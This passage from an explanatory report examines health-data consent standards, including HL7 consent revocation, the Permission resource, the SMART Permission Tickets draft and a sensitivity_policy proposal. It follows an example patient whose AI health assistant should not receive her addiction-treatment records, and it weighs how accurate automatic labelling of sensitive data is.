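Patient 123's exclusion requires the advanced level. A product at that level must recognise at least four subjects: substance abuse, psychiatric disorders, HIV, and sexual assault or domestic violence. Reproductive health is not on the minimum list, so the 16-year-old who wants to keep her contraceptive prescriptions from her mother could not rely on an advanced-level product to recognise them as sensitive.

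IHE does not define how to label the data or how to establish that a user may claim a certain purpose. It also leaves hospitals to decide what happens when the consent system fails, but suggests they might allow access where a patient's safety is at stake and refuse it elsewhere. IHE published the current version, 1.1.0, for trial use in February 2024.

### Learning that a patient has withdrawn consent

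A server can apply a consent correctly and still release data against the patient's wishes if its copy is out of date. HL7's *Scalable Consent Management* addresses this by defining one operation for filing a consent and another for revoking it. Revoking a consent marks it inactive but does not delete it, so an auditor can still see what the patient had agreed to. If the patient changes her mind about one clause, the hospital should revoke the old consent and file a new one instead of editing the original.

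Suppose Patient 123 gave her consent at a hospital, which shared a copy with the clinic:

1. The hospital records its own identifier in the consent as the manager, and the clinic must keep that identifier unchanged.
2. The clinic subscribes to changes in the consent.
3. On Wednesday, Patient 123 withdraws her consent at the hospital, which marks it as inactive.
4. The hospital notifies the clinic.
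5. The clinic updates its copy and refuses the assistant's next request for a token.

The clinic can still release data between the third and fifth steps. HL7 prefers subscriptions to regular checks because they shorten this delay. A system that cannot subscribe should fetch a fresh copy of the consent before each decision. An access token that the assistant already holds may still work until it expires, unless the FHIR server rechecks the consent for each request.

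If the company that runs the assistant lawfully holds a copy of the consent, it could also subscribe and delete her data when it learns of the withdrawal. The guide does not require either step. It covers keeping consent records up to date, but not what happens to copies of medical data obtained under them.

Conforming systems must also log each time they consult a consent, including when they refuse access. Patient 123 could then find out that an insurer had requested her record and been refused, which an ordinary log of disclosures would not show.

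HL7 members voted on the guide between December 2025 and January 2026, and Reese and Day reported in May that HL7 had scheduled publication for June. In the summer, HL7 (2026) was still planning further tests of its notifications for September. The working copy is version 1.0.0-preview.

### The Permission resource

A Consent resource records one patient's choices, while the Permission resource can hold rules for a whole organisation, such as a ban on agents reading psychotherapy notes. HL7 also intends Permission for servers that need to apply a patient's choices without seeing the full consent.

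Each Permission resource specifies how to combine its rules. Under the method `deny-overrides`, a refusal wins over any number of permissions. If P1 to Pn are the sets of resources that the rules permit and D1 to Dm are the sets they refuse, the server may release:

```
(P1 ∪ ... ∪ Pn) \ (D1 ∪ ... ∪ Dm)
```

One rule could permit access to Patient 123's prescriptions while another denies access to anything about addiction. SMART scopes can't express this kind of exclusion. The method used to combine the rules matters because `deny-unless-permit`, despite its name, gives priority to permissions and would release the buprenorphine prescription under these two rules.

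A rule can also name fields that the server must remove, so a hospital could release Patient 123's age without her address. The server can send a Permission resource with the data that lists the recipient's duties, such as not redisclosing it. The agent's software could then read these terms, but the server cannot enforce them.

Permission was part of the main R6 specification in an earlier ballot. HL7 has since moved immature resources into separate guides and now develops Permission in one of them. Parts of that guide no longer match the rest of R6. In one example, a Consent resource refers to a Permission resource through a field called `expression`, which HL7 has removed from Consent.

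### SMART Permission Tickets, step by step

With an ordinary SMART launch, Patient 123 would have to sign in and approve access at every hospital that holds her records. A Permission Ticket lets her decide once. It is a signed statement that an application can present to many data holders, including ones the issuer doesn't know about.

The draft defines four types of ticket: access by patients themselves, access by someone a patient has authorised, and two kinds of request from insurers. None is for a clinic preparing for a visit. In this example, Patient 123 therefore connects a health assistant of her own, on the same terms as before. The main parts of her ticket would be:

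```
{
  "iss": "https://consent-service.example",
  "aud": "https://health-network.example",
  "aud_type": "trust_framework",
  "exp": 1796490000,
  "ticket_type": "patient-self-access-v1",
  "presenter_binding": {"method": "jkt", "jkt": "fingerprint-of-key"},
  "subject": {"patient": {"birthDate": "1980-01-01"}},
  "access": {"smart_scopes": [
    "patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory",
    "patient/MedicationRequest.rs"
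  ]}
}
```

A consent service verifies Patient 123's identity, records what she wants to share and issues a signed ticket. The `presenter_binding` field contains a fingerprint of the assistant's key, so another application that obtained the ticket could not use it. *SMART Permission Tickets* recommends that tickets for interactive use expire within one to four hours, although a standing authorisation can last up to a year if she can revoke it.

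In the token exchange, the assistant sends the ticket to a hospital's authorisation server, along with separate proof of its identity and the scopes it wants. Patient 123 does not have to sign in there. A hospital that doesn't support tickets rejects the request as an unrecognised type of exchange.

To validate the ticket, the hospital checks the assistant's identity, the ticket's signature and expiry date, and whether it trusts the issuer for this type of ticket. It also checks that the ticket is meant for this hospital and that the assistant holds the right key. If Patient 123 can revoke the ticket, the hospital consults a list that the issuer publishes, and must refuse if it cannot get the list. Finally, it looks for her record and refuses if her details match no patient or more than one.

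**Intersection.** The hospital grants only the access that passes five limits:

```
requested scopes ∩ ticket ∩ client's eligibility ∩ ticket-type rules ∩ local policy and capability
```

If the assistant requests `patient/*.rs`, the ticket limits access to laboratory results and prescriptions. The hospital may limit it further, for example by withholding results that a doctor has not yet discussed with her. Two scopes inside the ticket still combine by union, as in SMART, but no ticket can add to what the hospital's policy allows.

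The assistant receives an ordinary access token and uses it to send its FHIR searches. The fingerprint in the ticket does not protect this token, so anyone who stole it could use it unless the hospital added other safeguards.

The hospital must enforce everything inside `access` or reject the ticket. Besides scopes, `access` can limit which period the data come from and which data holders may supply them. The ticket's other facts, such as who is asking and the type of ticket, help the hospital choose which of its policies to apply. They are the closest the ticket comes to recording a purpose, but it has no field for a specific one such as "tomorrow's visit".

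Like scopes, the draft does not cover later use, retention or redisclosure. It also does not distinguish AI agents from other clients. Each hospital or network decides whether an agent may use tickets. A hospital that wants stricter rules for agents must recognise them from their registration, because the ticket will not identify them as agents.

*SMART Permission Tickets* is a draft, version 0.1.0, dated 5 August 2026. Its developers hope that HL7 will eventually standardise it. A June copy rated access by patients themselves as ready for first implementations, but no real deployment had yet tried access by someone the patient had authorised.

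### Withholding a sensitive subject

The scopes in Patient 123's ticket still cover her buprenorphine prescription. Mandel's proposal, first written in May 2026 and revised in June, adds a field called `sensitivity_policy` with three settings:

- `withhold` lists subjects that the hospital must not release.
- `release_authorized` lists subjects that the patient has agreed to share. A hospital that normally keeps HIV data out of its FHIR interface could then release it, but does not have to.
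- `unlisted_sensitive_data` covers any other data that the hospital considers sensitive. The hospital can withhold it, treat it as authorised or follow its own policy, which is the default.

The hospital applies `withhold` first, so a note about both HIV and addiction stays hidden even if the patient has authorised the release of HIV data. It also withholds data whose classification is uncertain, and rejects the ticket if it cannot apply a rule.

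A hospital can safely honour a rule that withholds data even if it knows nothing about the issuer, because the rule cannot expand access. To honour a rule that releases HIV data, it has to trust that the issuer properly explained the choice to the patient. The draft has not settled what a hospital should require before releasing the data.

The June proposal may not work with the August version of the main draft. Mandel places `sensitivity_policy` outside the `access` part of the ticket and relies on a second field, `must_understand`, to make a hospital reject rules it does not recognise. Under the August draft, hospitals ignore unknown fields outside `access`, so one that recognised neither field would release the buprenorphine prescription. Moving `sensitivity_policy` into `access`, where the August draft already requires new limits to go, would solve the problem.

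### Excluding Patient 123's addiction treatment

Suppose that the hospital supports the proposal and that Patient 123's ticket contains this, with the codes shortened:

```
"sensitivity_policy": {
  "withhold": ["ETH"],
  "release_authorized": ["HIV"]
}
```

The labelling service has examined her record. The assistant requests all the laboratory results and prescriptions that the ticket allows:

| Item | Do the scopes cover it? | Subject label | Result |
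|---|---|---|---|
| Viral-load result | Yes | `HIV` | Released, if the hospital's policy allows |
| Antiretroviral prescription | Yes | `HIV` | Released, if the hospital's policy allows |
| Buprenorphine prescription | Yes | `ETH` | Withheld |
| Clinic note | No | `ETH`, `HIV` | Withheld |

The ticket gives her what she wanted, and no combination of ordinary scopes could reliably have done so, but the result depends on the third column.

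Suppose the labelling service identifies addiction treatment by the department that provided it. Patient 123's primary care doctor prescribed the buprenorphine, so the service adds no label. The server then finds nothing to withhold and returns the prescription with a normal success code. It does not reject the ticket, because it has applied the rule to the labels it had. IHE's method has the same weakness, since it usually treats data without a sensitive subject as having normal confidentiality.

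Mandel's instruction to withhold uncertain data helps only if the server can identify which data is uncertain. The hospital could treat every unlabelled resource as uncertain, but if it has labelled few of its records, the assistant would receive almost nothing. Mandel lists how to handle unknown classifications as an open question.

A service that labels every buprenorphine prescription as addiction treatment avoids this mistake, but it would also hide the prescription of a patient who takes the drug for pain and withholds addiction data.

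Using the ticket at several hospitals adds to the risk, because the exclusion applies at all of them but each hospital labels its own data. If one hospital has labelled the prescription but a second holds an unlabelled copy, the assistant still receives it from the second.

The ticket can also disclose the secret it protects. The assistant carries the ticket, and a ticket in the draft's format is signed but not encrypted, so the assistant's software can read that Patient 123 wants to withhold substance-use data. Another of Mandel's examples avoids this:

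```
"sensitivity_policy": {
  "release_authorized": ["HIV"],
  "unlisted_sensitive_data": "withhold"
}
```

This version never mentions addiction. It would also hide any psychiatric medicines, although Patient 123 did not ask to hide those, but it gives the assistant no reason to suspect one subject more than another. It names HIV, which the assistant will learn about anyway from her prescriptions.

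### How accurate are automatic labels?

Neither IHE nor Mandel sets a minimum accuracy for labels. The nearest measurement is the test by Thornton and colleagues, where language models correctly judged the sensitivity of synthetic documents about four times in five.

That test measured how well sensitivity could be judged, not whether a document concerned addiction. Recognising a named subject may be easier than judging sensitivity, but it may be harder when the evidence is a drug with two uses or one sentence in a long note. A fair test would need real FHIR records that several clinicians had labelled independently, and it would need to count missed items and false alarms separately.

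Even a fairly accurate service can fail a patient whose treatment appears in many places. Suppose Patient 123 has five resources about addiction: a prescription, a drug test, a note, an appointment and an insurance claim. If the service recognises each one with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it finds all five is p⁵:

| Items recognised | Chance of finding all five |
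|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A service that has no rule for buprenorphine will miss every prescription for it, while one that recognises a patient's addiction clinic might label all five correctly. A hospital can take advantage of this by having a person review the whole record once a label appears anywhere in it.

Language models could help most with free text, which lists of codes cannot classify. But if a model reads Patient 123's notes to label them, the hospital has to protect that model's logs and memory as carefully as the assistant's.

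### A commercial alternative

Some FHIR servers enforce consent without waiting for these drafts. Google Cloud sells an access-control system that checks each operation against both the hospital's policies and the patient's consents. A rule can depend on the requester's role, purpose and environment, and on the type, source or label of the data. Google compares it with SMART in a table, which includes these rows:

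| Capability | Google's system | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from both hospital and patient | Supported | Not supported |
| Several facts about the requester | Supported | Not supported |
| Detailed rules about the data | Supported | Limited by a single search query |
| Overlapping rules | Up to 200 hospital policies, and 200 consents per patient | On the order of 10 |
| Changed permissions apply to existing tokens | Possible | Not supported |

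This is Google's description of its own product, and it gives no test results to support it. It is also a little unfair to SMART, which leaves such matters to the hospital's underlying permissions. A server that supports SMART can check those permissions again at every request and refuse access even if the token is still valid. Google's own server also accepts SMART tokens, so a hospital can use both.

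The last row is still useful for a hospital to ask any supplier about, because it determines whether withdrawing consent blocks an agent's next search or only stops the agent from getting another access token.

### Who uses these standards?

There is little evidence of hospitals using these standards. The available sources mostly describe drafts, tests and advice, and do not report how many hospitals filter FHIR data according to patients' consents. Reese and Day write that organisations still interpret consent terms differently and review conflicting consents manually. For example, the consent a patient gives a hospital may expire when she goes home, while the consent she gives her insurer lasts until she revokes it.

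In February 2026, The Sequoia Project published a guide for health organisations on collecting and applying consent automatically, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Enhancing Health Data Sharing* (2026). A second guide advises states to align the definitions in their sensitive-data laws with technical standards, which would give labelling services a clearer rule to apply. The Sequoia Project published more guidance in the summer, including a sample consent form and a governance model.
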